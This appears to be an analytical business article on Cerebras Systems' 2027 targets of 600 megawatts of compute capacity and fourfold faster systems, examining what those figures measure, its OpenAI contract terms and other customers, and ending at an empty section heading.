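# Cerebras's targets for the end of 2027: 600 megawatts of compute and systems four times faster

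## What Cerebras sells and what a megawatt of compute measures

In August 2026 Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the AI chip maker Cerebras Systems, said the company expects to provide 600 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reported that Feldman also expects its systems to run four times as fast by then. The capacity target is measured in electrical power, and the speed target in how fast the systems produce text.

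### The company and its chip

Cerebras, based in Sunnyvale, California, builds AI computers around an unusually large processor. Chip factories print circuits on thin round slices of silicon called wafers and normally cut each wafer into dozens of chips. A GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI work, consists of one or two of those pieces in a package. Large AI models need many GPUs connected by cables and switches. Cerebras instead uses the whole wafer as one chip. Its third-generation chip, the WSE-3, has an area of 46,225 square millimeters, 58 times that of Nvidia's B200 chip, according to the prospectus for its stock listing (Cerebras, 2026). A piece of silicon that large inevitably has some flaws, so the design includes spare cores (small processing units) and routes data around the defective ones. The wafer has 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are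 in use, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* by Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

The main benefit of the wafer's size is fast memory. GPUs hold an AI model's data mostly in high-bandwidth memory, which sits in separate chips beside the processor. Cerebras uses SRAM, a faster type that sits on the processor itself. Cerebras says the WSE-3 can move 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) a second between its memory and its cores, 2,625 times as much as a B200 package. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so the entire wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, while a single package of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, according to Xie and colleagues. The connections between wafers are also slow by industry standards. A model too big for one wafer has to be spread over several, and Cerebras ran Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized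 model by current standards, on four.

Cerebras sells its wafers only in complete computers with their own power supplies and liquid cooling. The CS-3 contains one wafer, and a rack of the CS-4, which the company launched in August 2026, contains three. On a June 2026 call with investors, reproduced in MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026), Feldman explained that customers can buy a CS-3 for their own premises or buy time on one through a cloud service. A customer who buys the machine has to find a building and electricity for it. In its own cloud business, Cerebras keeps the machine, leases space in another company's data center, and charges by the token (the unit of text a model processes) or for reserved capacity.

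Cerebras's revenue has shifted quickly from hardware towards cloud and other services. Cerebras (2026), its results release for the second quarter of 2026, reported $126.0 million from cloud and other services and $54.1 million from hardware. In the same quarter of 2025, the figures were $33.0 million and $70.3 million. Hardware was still ahead in the first quarter of 2026, at $110.6 million to $82.8 million, according to Cerebras's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator. Running a cloud requires powered buildings as well as the factories and parts needed to sell hardware, which is why Cerebras now has a target in megawatts.

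Cerebras was founded in 2016 and delivered its first systems in 2020, initially to a few customers in supercomputing and the life sciences. It opened its inference cloud in August 2024 and filed to list its shares the following month. That listing stalled while the company's ties to G42 were under scrutiny, according to Nolan and Goldman's *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’ as shares double* (2026). G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi, supplied 85% of Cerebras's revenue in 2024. Cerebras withdrew the filing in late 2025, saying it no longer reflected the state of the business, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2026). In December 2025 it signed a contract to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing. It filed again in April 2026, and in May it sold 30 million shares at $185 each, raising $5.55 billion. The company later put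 the gross proceeds at $6.4 billion, which is consistent with its underwriters using their option to buy a further 4.5 million shares. By the end of June it held $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments.

### Tokens, speed per user and throughput

Cerebras's cloud customers pay mostly for inference, which is running a trained AI model to produce answers. Training is the earlier, separate job of creating the model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often pieces of words, and it answers a prompt in two stages.

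In the reading stage (prefill), the whole prompt is already available, so the hardware can process many of its tokens at once, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. In the writing stage (decode), each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model has to produce them in order, however much hardware it has. The cores also have to fetch the model's stored numbers from memory again for every new token, so memory speed largely determines how fast the model writes. The wafer's SRAM helps most at this stage.

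The two stages place different demands on hardware, so some operators plan to run them on different chips, which is called disaggregated inference. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, intends to read prompts on its own Trainium chips and write answers on Cerebras systems. Cerebras has a similar project with the chip maker AMD. According to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026), Cerebras and Nvidia announced on December 1, 2026, that they would pair Nvidia's GB300 systems with the CS-3 in the same way, but gave no performance or power figures.

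"Fast" can mean two things here. Speed per user is the number of tokens per second that one person receives. Throughput is the number that a system produces for all its users together. Xie and colleagues compare the choice to a Ferrari and a bus. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that one system serves 10 people at 2,000 tokens per second each, and another serves 400 people at 100 tokens per second each:

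| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Users at once | 10 | 400 |
| Speed per user (tokens per second) | 2,000 | 100 |
| Throughput (tokens per second) | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Wait for a 3,000-token answer | 1.5 seconds | 30 seconds |

System A generates text twenty times as fast for each user but produces half as much in total. At the same price per token, System B earns twice as much. System A earns more only if customers will pay over twice as much per token for speed, and Cerebras's business depends on customers paying such a premium.

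An operator can run a machine faster for each user by serving fewer people at once, or serve more people at a lower speed. Memory limits how many people it can serve at once, because each open conversation takes up space alongside the model, and longer conversations take up more. With 44 gigabytes of memory per wafer, Cerebras's systems are better suited to serving a few users quickly than many users slowly.

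A system's speed alone does not show how many people it can serve, and Feldman gave a separate figure for throughput, a twentyfold increase. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), a post on its product plans, gives goals for both speed and throughput for the CS-5, the system it plans for 2027. For the largest models, the goals are up to 5,000 tokens per second per user and 3 million tokens per second per megawatt. Dividing the second number by the first gives 600 users at a time for each megawatt, but only if a system can reach both at once, which the post does not establish. Since operators usually gain speed by giving up throughput, it is safer to read the two numbers as separate maximums.

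### What a megawatt measures and what it hides

A megawatt is a million watts, a rate of using electricity. It measures computing capacity only indirectly, but the industry uses it because power often limits how much hardware a site can run. The grid connection, transformers and cooling equipment set that limit, and they stay in place for many years while the computers inside change. A customer can therefore sign for capacity in 2027 before anyone knows exactly which machines will fill it. Power is also the largest operating expense in AI computing, according to Cerebras.

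A figure in megawatts doesn't show how much work the machines do with the power. A CS-3 draws about 23 kilowatts and a CS-4 rack 125 to 135 kilowatts, according to *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article. At those rates, one megawatt runs about 43 CS-3s, with one wafer each, or seven or eight CS-4 racks, with 21 to 24 wafers in total. Each CS-4 wafer works about twice as fast as a CS-3 wafer, which nearly offsets the smaller number of wafers, and Xie and colleagues see at best a slight improvement in performance per watt. Cerebras's product page, *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* (2026), advertises up to ten times the CS-3's throughput per watt. The two comparisons may measure different things, since SemiAnalysis reasons from the hardware's power and clock speed, while Cerebras gives a best case for throughput. Estimating how many tokens 600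 megawatts can produce still requires choosing a figure within that range.

The choice of model matters just as much. The four wafers that held Llama 3 70B would draw roughly 100 kilowatts in CS-3 systems, so a megawatt could run about ten copies. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open model more than twenty times as large. Xie and colleagues estimate that using it to serve 256 requests at once, with room for a million tokens in each, would take around 40 systems. A single copy would therefore draw about a megawatt.

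Where Cerebras systems share the work with AMD or Amazon chips, a megawatt figure for the whole installation includes both makers' hardware. The figure is the same whether the machines are busy or idle.

There is a more basic ambiguity about where to put the meter. The power that the computers themselves use is the IT load. A data center draws more than that in total, because it also has to run pumps, chillers and fans and loses some power in its electrical equipment. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio between the two:

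PUE = total power of the data center ÷ IT load

Cerebras did not specify in its August results release whether Feldman's 600 megawatts is IT load or the total for the buildings. The difference depends on the PUE, where 1.0 would mean no overhead. This example assumes a PUE of 1.3, which was not measured at any Cerebras site. If the 600 megawatts is IT load, the buildings would draw 600 × 1.3 = 780 megawatts. If it is the total for the buildings, the computers would get 600 ÷ 1.3, or about 462 megawatts. The 138 megawatts of overhead would be enough to run about 6,000 CS-3s.

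Cooling is a large part of the overhead, and the CS-3 needs cold water. The company's data center in Oklahoma City has 6,000 tons of chiller capacity, enough to remove about 21 megawatts of heat, according to Xie and colleagues. The plant chills water to 5°C, and the water reaches the computers at about 21°C. Nvidia's NVL72 racks accept water as warm as 45°C, so operators can use outside air for more of the year and run chillers less. Other things being equal, a building full of CS-3s will have a higher PUE than one full of NVL72s.

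### From a signed lease to paying customers

Even with the meter in an agreed place, a company can count its megawatts at different moments. For a cloud business like Cerebras's, capacity usually comes into being in this order:

1. Cerebras signs a lease for a certain amount of power in a data center. The building may be in use already, under construction or still on paper.
2. The owner builds or refits it, connects the power and installs liquid cooling, then hands over the space.
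3. Cerebras installs its computers and tests them.
4. Engineers load the models, and customers start to use the machines and pay for them.

Contracted capacity, which starts at step 1, is all the power Cerebras has signed for, whether or not the building is ready. Live capacity, which starts at step 4, covers only systems that are running and serving customers. The gap between the two can last a long time, and much of it is outside the company's control. Cerebras warned investors that many of the data centers it leases need extensive refitting, that delays by their owners had already caused it trouble, and that it had been in disputes with some of them. Cerebras can shorten step 3 itself. It designed the CS-4 so that staff can install and test the power equipment before the processors arrive. The company says this cuts the installation of a rack from days to hours, though that doesn't help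 if the building has no electricity yet.

The capacity target combines live capacity with capacity that is only under contract. In its August results release, Cerebras reported more than 600 megawatts of data-center capacity "live and under contract for delivery by the end of 2027", without saying how much was live. A building that its owner hands over in the last week of December 2027 would fit that description even if it had no working computers in it.

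In June 2026, Cerebras's chief financial officer, Bob Komin, told investors that the company was renting back some systems it had sold to a customer, because it had more orders than it could serve while its own sites were still under construction. He expected the extra rent to reduce the cloud business's profit margin by 10 to 15 percentage points for a time. The company's shares fell 10%. In *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*, Dina (2026) attributed the fall to the shortage of data-center space and its effect on margins.

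## What Cerebras has said about capacity and speed

Cerebras published the capacity target with its second-quarter results on August 12, 2026, and Feldman gave Reuters the fourfold speed target around the launch of the CS-4 on August 18. The wording varies between statements, and some of the differences change what the company would have to do by the end of 2027.

### The August statements

Cerebras launched the CS-4 in San Francisco at its annual Supernova event. According to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*, Feldman told Reuters that the company expected to get "four times as fast between now and the end of 2027" and to reach 20 times the throughput. Techzine, which also drew on Reuters, attributed the speed and throughput figures to Feldman and the 600-megawatt figure to the company.

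Feldman had given the capacity figure six days earlier, on a call with investors. According to 杨's Chinese translation of the call, *Cerebras电话会* ("Cerebras conference call"), he said Cerebras had secured more than 600 megawatts of data-center capacity in the previous seven months, all of it either live or due for delivery by the end of 2027. He called data-center space the bottleneck for the whole industry and said 600 megawatts was still far less than Cerebras needed.

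Cerebras made the claim in two ways in its results release of the same day. At the top, it announced "600 MW of data center capacity now under contract". Further down, it gave a total of more than 600 megawatts "live and under contract for delivery by the end of 2027". That total evidently combines live and contracted capacity, since Feldman described it on the call as either live or under contract, and *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip*, a note by the analyst firm Futurum, also uses the phrase "live or under contract".

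### Three readings of 600 megawatts

Depending on the wording, the target can mean that Cerebras has signed for 600 megawatts, that building owners have handed over 600 megawatts, or that Cerebras has 600 megawatts of systems running.

| Reading | Closest wording | Position on August 12, 2026 | Still to happen by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed for | Cerebras: "now under contract" | Complete | Nothing, unless a lease falls through |
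| Handed over | Cerebras: "under contract for delivery" | Partly complete, by an undisclosed amount | Owners finish the remaining buildings and hand them over |
| Running | Techzine: Cerebras expects to deliver the compute capacity | Partly complete, by an undisclosed amount | Cerebras also installs and tests its systems, and customers start using them |

On the first reading, Cerebras had reached 600 megawatts more than sixteen months before the deadline, so the figure isn't really a target. The second reading fits the company's wording best. When a data center is under contract for delivery, the owner normally delivers the space to the tenant. In Techzine's version, Cerebras is the one delivering, so the recipients would be its customers. The two deliveries can be months apart.

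Suppose, with invented numbers, that by December 31, 2027, Cerebras has signed for 620 megawatts, the owners have handed over 540, and Cerebras has systems running on 430. It would have met the 600-megawatt target if signed capacity counts, missed it by 60 megawatts if only capacity handed over counts, and missed it by 170 if only capacity in use counts. Only the 430 megawatts would be producing tokens and earning money from cloud customers.

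The Next Web's wording allows an even weaker reading. Its article says Cerebras forecasts 600 megawatts "live and under contract by the end of 2027", without the words "for delivery", so a lease signed in December 2027 for a building due in 2029 would count. The article also uses "guides", a word investors associate with formal financial forecasts. But the formal outlook for 2026 in Cerebras's release covers only revenue and profit margins. The company listed the 600 megawatts separately, among its business highlights.

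The company's revenue plan gives a better idea of how much capacity it expects to have running. Komin said in the release that Cerebras plans to more than triple its revenue in 2027, and on the call Feldman made a similar forecast for core revenue. Core revenue leaves out data-center costs passed on to customers and adds back an accounting charge for warrants (rights to buy Cerebras shares) given to customers. Cerebras expected core revenue of $880 million to $890 million in 2026, so tripling it would bring in more than $2.6 billion. Earning that much from a cloud business would require data centers to be running well before the end of the year. But the number of megawatts can't be calculated from the revenue plan, because Cerebras also sells hardware and the price per megawatt varies by contract.

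### How the capacity figure developed during 2026

Feldman told investors on a call in August that Cerebras was still on a steep learning curve with data centers at the end of 2025, but had since become good at building them. The company signed for 600 megawatts in the seven months before the call, an average of about 86 megawatts a month. That period began in mid-January, a few weeks after Cerebras signed its 750-megawatt contract with OpenAI.

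Feldman gave two reasons for the fast pace. The first was that inference doesn't need the huge single sites that training does, so Cerebras can spread its systems over many smaller ones. By August it had sites in Europe as well as North America. The second was that the company had developed a standard procedure for choosing a site, installing the machines and connecting customers. The first reason is technically plausible, since separate customers' requests don't have to run in the same building. The second is harder to judge from outside, and Feldman was describing his own company's work.

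The news about capacity was worse in late June, when Dina reported on the shortage of space. Seven weeks later, Cerebras reported that it had "increased" its capacity to more than 600 megawatts, but the release didn't include the previous total, so readers can't tell from it how much the company had added since June.

The release and the call also differ on what the 600 megawatts covers. In the release it is a total, but on the call Feldman described it as capacity secured in the past seven months. Both descriptions can't be exactly right, because Cerebras was already running a cloud service before January and must have had some data-center space then. Either the total was noticeably higher than 600 megawatts, or Feldman included some older sites. His list of locations doesn't settle which, because in the translation it gives no megawatts and leaves out Oklahoma City, where Cerebras has a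 data center.

Cerebras also mentioned a "pipeline" of further data-center sites it might lease, which it measures in gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). These sites are not part of the 600 megawatts. The release doesn't say how likely a lease has to be before the company counts the site, so the figure mainly indicates that Cerebras was still looking for space.

The company also uses the word "capacity" for its factories. In the August release, it said manufacturing capacity would increase more than tenfold in 2026. 杨 puts the starting point in the first half of 2025, which makes the increase less steep than a tenfold rise within one year. According to the investment platform Webull's summary of the call, output capacity had already grown fourfold from that starting point, and Cerebras expected a further three- to fourfold increase in 2027. Factory output matters most for the third reading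 of the target, since a finished building can't provide compute until its machines have been supplied. Cerebras said it had secured the silicon wafers it needed from its manufacturer, TSMC, and that its systems don't use high-bandwidth memory or some of the other components in short supply.

Cerebras reported its next results on November 12. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, linked a 17% rise in the shares to higher revenue and a new agreement with Microsoft. According to International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026), the company had $26.1 billion in future revenue commitments and was under growing pressure to expand its computing capacity and overcome continuing data-center shortages. The 600-megawatt figure is as of August 12 and may have changed with the November results.

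### Four times as fast as what?

In his remark to Reuters, Feldman used "now" as his starting point but didn't name the system he was comparing against. In mid-August 2026, "now" could mean the CS-4, Cerebras's newest product, or the CS-3, which did most of the work for customers. Cerebras had sent CS-4 samples to a small number of customers and planned to widen supply later in the quarter, according to 东方财富网's *Cerebras推出CS-4系统强势对标英伟达* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch.

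The choice of baseline matters because Cerebras (2026) described the CS-4 in its launch announcement as up to twice as fast as the CS-3. At the time of the remark, the company therefore needed one more doubling to reach its goal if the baseline is the CS-3, but the full fourfold gain if it is the CS-4.

Feldman's comments on the August 12 call suggest that the baseline is the CS-3. He told investors to expect a new system every year for the next few years, each twice as fast as the one before, and said the CS-5 was on schedule for the second half of 2027. At that rate, the CS-5 would be four times as fast as the CS-3 but only twice as fast as the CS-4. Nothing in his published remark to Reuters suggests that he had changed the plan within a week of the call, though he might have meant a more ambitious goal.

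His meaning of "fast" is clearer. On the call, he used "speed" to mean speed per user, as distinct from throughput, and he presumably did the same with Reuters, since he gave separate figures for speed and throughput. He didn't specify a model, a prompt length or a number of simultaneous users, all of which affect measured speed, so Cerebras's systems could be four times faster on one model but not on another.

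The deadline for throughput also varies slightly. On the call, Feldman promised a more than twentyfold increase within 18 months, or by mid-February 2028, while the deadline in the remark to Reuters was the end of 2027. His promise on the call was also about "solutions", which may include Cerebras systems paired with other companies' chips. Cerebras says pairing its systems with AMD's can raise throughput by up to five times without reducing speed, so part of the twentyfold gain could come from AMD's hardware.

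Like the capacity target, the speed target can be met in more than one sense. Cerebras could launch the CS-5 in late 2027 with samples for a few customers, as it did with the CS-4, and reasonably say that it had met the target, even though most of its data centers would still contain older machines. In August, Cerebras didn't promise 600 megawatts of systems that are four times as fast, and the CS-5 timetable makes that unlikely by the end of 2027. Multiplying the two targets to estimate Cerebras's total output would probably give a figure that is much too high.

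### What a forecast commits the company to

US securities law treats a company's forecasts, or forward-looking statements, differently from its statements of fact. Forecasts can cover things like next year's revenue or the opening of a building. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win damages from a listed company over a forecast that turns out to be wrong if the company labeled it as a forecast and described the important risks alongside it. Without such warnings, investors would still have to prove that the company knew the forecast was false or misleading when it made it.

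The August release has a long section of this kind, in which Cerebras warned that it might fail to secure enough data-center space or capital, that it had little experience of operating at its current size, and that it depended on a few large customers, including OpenAI. It told readers not to rely too heavily on its forecasts and said it had no obligation to update them unless the law requires it. So if a later release leaves out the 600-megawatt target, that alone doesn't mean Cerebras has abandoned it.

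The protection for forecasts doesn't cover statements about the present, such as Cerebras's statement on August 12 that 600 megawatts were "now under contract." If Cerebras knowingly misled investors about this, it could face fraud claims. The delivery date at the end of 2027 and the speed and throughput figures are forecasts. The announcement is therefore fairly good evidence that the contracts exist and much weaker evidence that the buildings will be ready on time.

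Cerebras also sent the release to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In the cover document, Cerebras' *Form 8-K* (2026), the company said that it was "furnishing" the release and that the commission should not treat it as "filed". Under section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, companies have an extra liability to investors who rely on a false statement in a filed document. Companies routinely furnish their results releases, so the choice doesn't suggest that Cerebras doubted its number. The general rules against fraud still apply to furnished documents.

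No accounting standard defines a megawatt of data-center capacity, so Cerebras can decide which sites to include and where to measure the power. It can also miss the target without breaking any promise to its shareholders, though they might sell their shares and investors might trust the next forecast less. Only its contracts with customers could legally require Cerebras to have a given number of megawatts running by a given date.

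## What the customer contracts require

The largest of these contracts is the 750-megawatt agreement that Cerebras and OpenAI announced in January 2026. It requires Cerebras to deliver the capacity and OpenAI to pay for it.

### The OpenAI agreement

Cerebras said in its prospectus that it expected to deploy the 750 megawatts from 2026 through 2028 in tranches, which are blocks of capacity that the contract requires by set dates. OpenAI buys each tranche for three or four years and can extend that to five years in total. It starts paying for a tranche when Cerebras delivers it, and it also reimburses some data-center costs. The commitment is take-or-pay, so OpenAI owes the fees whether or not it uses the machines.

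In its first-quarter results release, Cerebras (2026) valued the deal at more than $20 billion. Spread over 750 megawatts and three or four years, $20 billion is about $6.7 million to $8.9 million per megawatt per year. This estimate is rough because the release doesn't break down the total, some of which may be reimbursed costs.

Under the plan announced in January, Cerebras builds or leases the data centers and fills them with its machines, and OpenAI uses them as a cloud service, according to The American Bazaar. Talks began in August 2025, after Cerebras showed that its chips ran OpenAI's open models more efficiently than GPUs did. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would add the capacity to its inference systems in phases, to make its AI respond faster. One early product is Codex-Spark, a coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware.

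OpenAI has an option to buy another 1.25 gigawatts, for deployment by the end of 2030. That would bring the total to 2 gigawatts, more than three times the 600-megawatt target. The companies would have to agree on delivery dates for the extra capacity, so the option doesn't affect what Cerebras owes by the end of 2027.

In January 2026 OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest to speed up its engineering, manufacturing and data-center expansion. Cerebras is to repay the loan in equal installments over three years, starting after it delivers the last tranche of the prospectus's "initial 250 MW", and the loan matures no later than December 31, 2032. Cerebras can also repay in computing capacity, hardware or services, and OpenAI then waives the interest on that part. At the end of March 2026, Cerebras carried the loan on its balance sheet at $983 million and classed $621 million of that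 as a current liability, which normally means due within a year. Equal installments would make only about a third of the loan due in any one year, so Cerebras may have expected to repay much of it in capacity.

OpenAI also received a warrant for up to 33.4 million non-voting Cerebras shares, at a price so low that the whole lot would cost it about $334. It can buy the shares only as they vest, which happens in stages:

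| Shares | Part of the warrant | Condition for vesting |
|---|---|---|
| 4,459,337 | 13% | Cerebras receives the $1 billion loan (met in January 2026) |
| 5,574,171 | 17% | Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, based on a 30-day average share price, or OpenAI makes certain payments, whichever comes first |
| 23,411,518 | 70% | Delivery dates for the tranches arrive, including tranches under the option |

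The warrant vests in full only if OpenAI buys all 2 gigawatts. At the closing price of $105.36 on December 4, 2026, all the shares would be worth about $3.5 billion, so the warrant amounts to a large discount for OpenAI if it keeps buying. It also gives OpenAI a reason to want Cerebras to succeed, though that reason weakens when the share price falls.

### What happens when a tranche is late

Besides dates and megawatts, the agreement specifies how many data centers Cerebras must spread the tranches over and the minimum capacity of each campus. That minimum limits how far Cerebras can rely, for OpenAI's capacity, on the many smaller sites that Feldman credits for its fast expansion. The sites must also meet physical and cybersecurity requirements, which rules out some landlords.

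If Cerebras misses a delivery date, it may owe OpenAI service credits (deductions from OpenAI's bill), refunds or damages, and OpenAI can cancel part or all of the agreement. The prospectus describes these penalties in general terms, so the example below uses invented details. It assumes that a tranche of 50 megawatts is due on July 1, 2027, that Cerebras has 30 days from the due date to remedy a missed delivery, and that OpenAI can cancel 90 days after the due date.

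1. On July 1 the tranche isn't ready. OpenAI pays nothing for it yet.
2. Cerebras has until July 31 to finish. If it does, it has lost up to a month of fees but owes no penalty.
3. From August 1, Cerebras owes service credits, which OpenAI deducts from its monthly fees.
4. After September 29, OpenAI can cancel the tranche. It could also choose to wait and keep collecting credits.

At the rough price above, the monthly fee for 50 megawatts would be $28 million to $37 million, so a three-month delay would put off about $83 million to $111 million of revenue, before any credits. Cerebras would probably also be paying for machines it had already built, and paying rent if the landlord had handed over the space.

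Cerebras warned investors that a delay by a data-center landlord may not excuse Cerebras from its own obligations, and that the penalties the landlord pays may not cover Cerebras's losses. Cerebras therefore carries much of the risk of construction projects it doesn't control.

If the whole agreement were cancelled, Cerebras might have to repay the outstanding loan immediately, with interest, unless the cause was a serious breach by OpenAI that OpenAI had failed to fix. OpenAI could also take control of the bank account that holds the loan money.

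In November 2026, Sina Finance (2026), a Chinese financial news service, reported that Feldman said delivery of OpenAI's first capacity was behind schedule because of delays in data-center contracts.

### How much of the 600 megawatts OpenAI would take

The delivery schedule is usually reported as 250 megawatts a year. Claw Times, a news site that draws on CNBC's reporting, gave that rate for 2026, 2027 and 2028. If that rate is right, Cerebras must deliver 500 megawatts to OpenAI by the end of 2027, leaving about 100 of its targeted 600 megawatts for other customers.

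The prospectus partly supports the schedule. It gives the total of 750 megawatts and the period from 2026 through 2028, and the loan terms refer to an initial 250 megawatts in more than one tranche. An even split over three years fits these terms, but so would 150 megawatts in 2026 and 300 in each of the next two years.

Cerebras's accounts provide another check on the reported schedule. At the end of 2025 the company had $24.6 billion of signed business still to deliver, and according to Claw Times it expected to book 15% of that, or about $3.7 billion, in 2026 and 2027. If Cerebras delivered 250 megawatts a year at a steady pace, OpenAI would have an average of 125 megawatts in 2026 and 375 in 2027. At $6.7 million to $8.9 million per megawatt per year, it would pay $3.3 billion to $4.4 billion over the two years. The $3.7 billion falls within that range, but it covers all of Cerebras's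 customers, so little of it could come from anyone else. The accounts are therefore consistent with the schedule, and fit it better if many of the tranches arrive late in the year.

It is also unclear whether the 500 and the 600 count the same kind of megawatt. The OpenAI agreement covers "AI inference compute capacity", while Cerebras's August announcement was about "data center capacity". Either phrase could refer to IT load or to the total for the buildings. With the same assumed PUE of 1.3 as before, the possible combinations give very different results:

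| OpenAI's 500 MW | Cerebras's 600 MW | Part of the 600 MW that OpenAI needs | Left for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same measure | Same measure | 500 MW | 100 MW |
| IT load | Whole buildings | 650 MW | None, and 50 MW short |
| Whole buildings | IT load | 385 MW | 215 MW |

Landlords commonly lease data-center space by IT load, the power that reaches the machines, and customers who reserve computing capacity care mostly about that power too. Both figures probably use the same measure, but if they don't, Cerebras could have twice as much spare capacity or none.

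The sum also assumes that all of OpenAI's machines will be in data centers that Cerebras leases. That is clearly the main plan, because Cerebras expects the agreement to raise the share of its revenue that comes from cloud services. But Cerebras also told investors that the split between hardware and cloud revenue will depend on how OpenAI chooses to take delivery. If OpenAI took 100 megawatts as hardware in its own buildings, Cerebras would need only 400 of its 600 megawatts for OpenAI, leaving 200.

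Cerebras is renting back systems from a customer, and Quartz (2026) reported that the extra cost would continue for the rest of 2026. If Cerebras counts such systems towards the 600 megawatts, the total includes some capacity that it will have to give back.

A building that Cerebras receives in December 2027 could count towards the 600 megawatts, but it would be too late for a tranche due that month because OpenAI needs working computers. To meet a 500-megawatt obligation on time, Cerebras would need most of its space well before the end of the year.

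The 100-megawatt figure is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but it could be wrong by more than 100 megawatts in either direction. Cerebras also needs more leases for 2028, even if it signs no other customers, because the full 750 megawatts is 150 more than it had secured in August.

### The other customers

How much the remaining capacity matters depends on where the other customers put their machines. Customers that host Cerebras systems themselves probably don't use any of the 600 megawatts, but they still compete with OpenAI for the systems Cerebras makes.

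In March 2026, AWS signed a term sheet to become the first of the largest cloud companies to run Cerebras systems in its own data centers. According to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, AWS will offer them through Bedrock, its service for running AI models. The term sheet is binding on price, exclusivity and minimum capacity, and it includes an initial lease of several years. When Cerebras published its prospectus in May, the companies still had to negotiate the final agreements, and the prospectus didn't give a starting date for the service.

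AWS also has a warrant to buy 2.7 million shares at $100 each, which vests mainly if AWS buys far more than the initial lease covers. With the shares at about $105, the warrant is worth much less than OpenAI's nearly free shares. Its terms show that both sides have at least considered a much larger deal, and Cerebras told investors that AWS could become a major source of revenue.

Feldman told CNBC that the newer agreement, with Microsoft, could start to bring in revenue in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). A start that soon would require either space that is nearly ready or systems that Microsoft installs in its own buildings. Microsoft would use part of the 600 megawatts in the first case but probably not in the second. Cerebras announced the 600 megawatts three months before the Microsoft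 deal, so it may since have leased more space. Microsoft's online marketplace was already selling access to Cerebras's cloud, but that arrangement doesn't reserve any particular amount of capacity.

Oracle, another large cloud company, is not among the cloud partners named in Cerebras's prospectus, so that list gives no reason to set aside part of the 600 megawatts for it. OpenAI is an important customer of both companies and buys a great deal of computing from Oracle.

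G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), both in Abu Dhabi, are Cerebras's longest-standing large customers. Together they supplied 86% of its revenue in 2025 (MBZUAI 62%, G42 24%). They are related parties under accounting rules, so the shift in revenue from G42 to MBZUAI that year reduced Cerebras's dependence less than it might seem. Both have paid large sums in advance for Cerebras systems. Machines they host themselves would not count toward the 600 megawatts. But Cerebras expects to earn much of its future revenue by selling cloud capacity to OpenAI, G42 and MBZUAI, and any of that capacity in buildings Cerebras leases would count toward the 600.

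Most of the smaller customers use Cerebras's own cloud. They include makers of AI coding tools, where speed is especially useful because a programmer is often waiting for the answer. Asplund, in *OpenAI's side chip*, named Cognition and Windsurf as examples from December 2025, so these companies are already receiving service. The prospectus mentions Lovable as a fast-growing coding tool in a passage about the market, but doesn't identify it as a customer. The August results release added the security company CrowdStrike to the list of customers and partners.

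The smaller cloud customers' contracts don't have to specify megawatts, and many are short, so Cerebras can adjust this part of its business more easily than the OpenAI part. If it doesn't have enough space, it can stop accepting new pay-as-you-go customers, while missing an OpenAI tranche carries penalties. A shortage would therefore affect the coding companies first, even though they help make Cerebras less dependent on OpenAI.

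The OpenAI agreement also bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to some named competitors of OpenAI. Other large AI developers are among the most obvious buyers of fast inference, so Cerebras may have to sell its spare capacity to many smaller customers.

### Signed business not yet delivered

Cerebras reports the value of business that customers have signed for but that the company hasn't yet delivered and booked as revenue. This figure, called remaining performance obligations, was $24.6 billion at the end of 2025 and $25.4 billion in the second-quarter results. The $26.1 billion that International Business Times reported in November is presumably the same measure after the third quarter.

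Most of the total comes from OpenAI. MicroVentures, an investment platform, called OpenAI's share significant but gave no percentage. If the total includes the agreement's full value of more than $20 billion, OpenAI accounted for at least four-fifths of it at the end of 2025. Some of that money may be reimbursement for data-center costs, which counts as revenue but brings Cerebras almost no profit.

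Under US accounting rules, the figure excludes purchases that customers can choose not to make, including the 1.25 gigawatts OpenAI has an option to buy and anything AWS might buy beyond its commitments. It also generally excludes payments by the token, unless a customer has bought the tokens in advance, and companies may omit contracts of a year or less. The total therefore gives little information about Cerebras's smaller cloud customers, and it understates what the company could sell if demand stays strong.

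The figure could also overstate what Cerebras will collect, because it assumes that Cerebras delivers. If OpenAI canceled a late tranche, that tranche's value would drop out of the total. The figure also doesn't measure capacity, since a four-year contract for 50 megawatts adds more to it than a three-year one, although both need the same space.

Between December 2025 and June 2026, the total rose by $0.8 billion, while Cerebras recorded about $374 million of revenue. Cerebras therefore added roughly $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion of new commitments in those six months, depending on how much of the revenue came from contracts already in the total. That is more than twice its revenue for the period, so Cerebras was selling quickly by its earlier standards. But the addition is small next to the OpenAI contract, and at that rate Cerebras would need years to build up as much business with other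 customers.

### An assured buyer or a single point of failure

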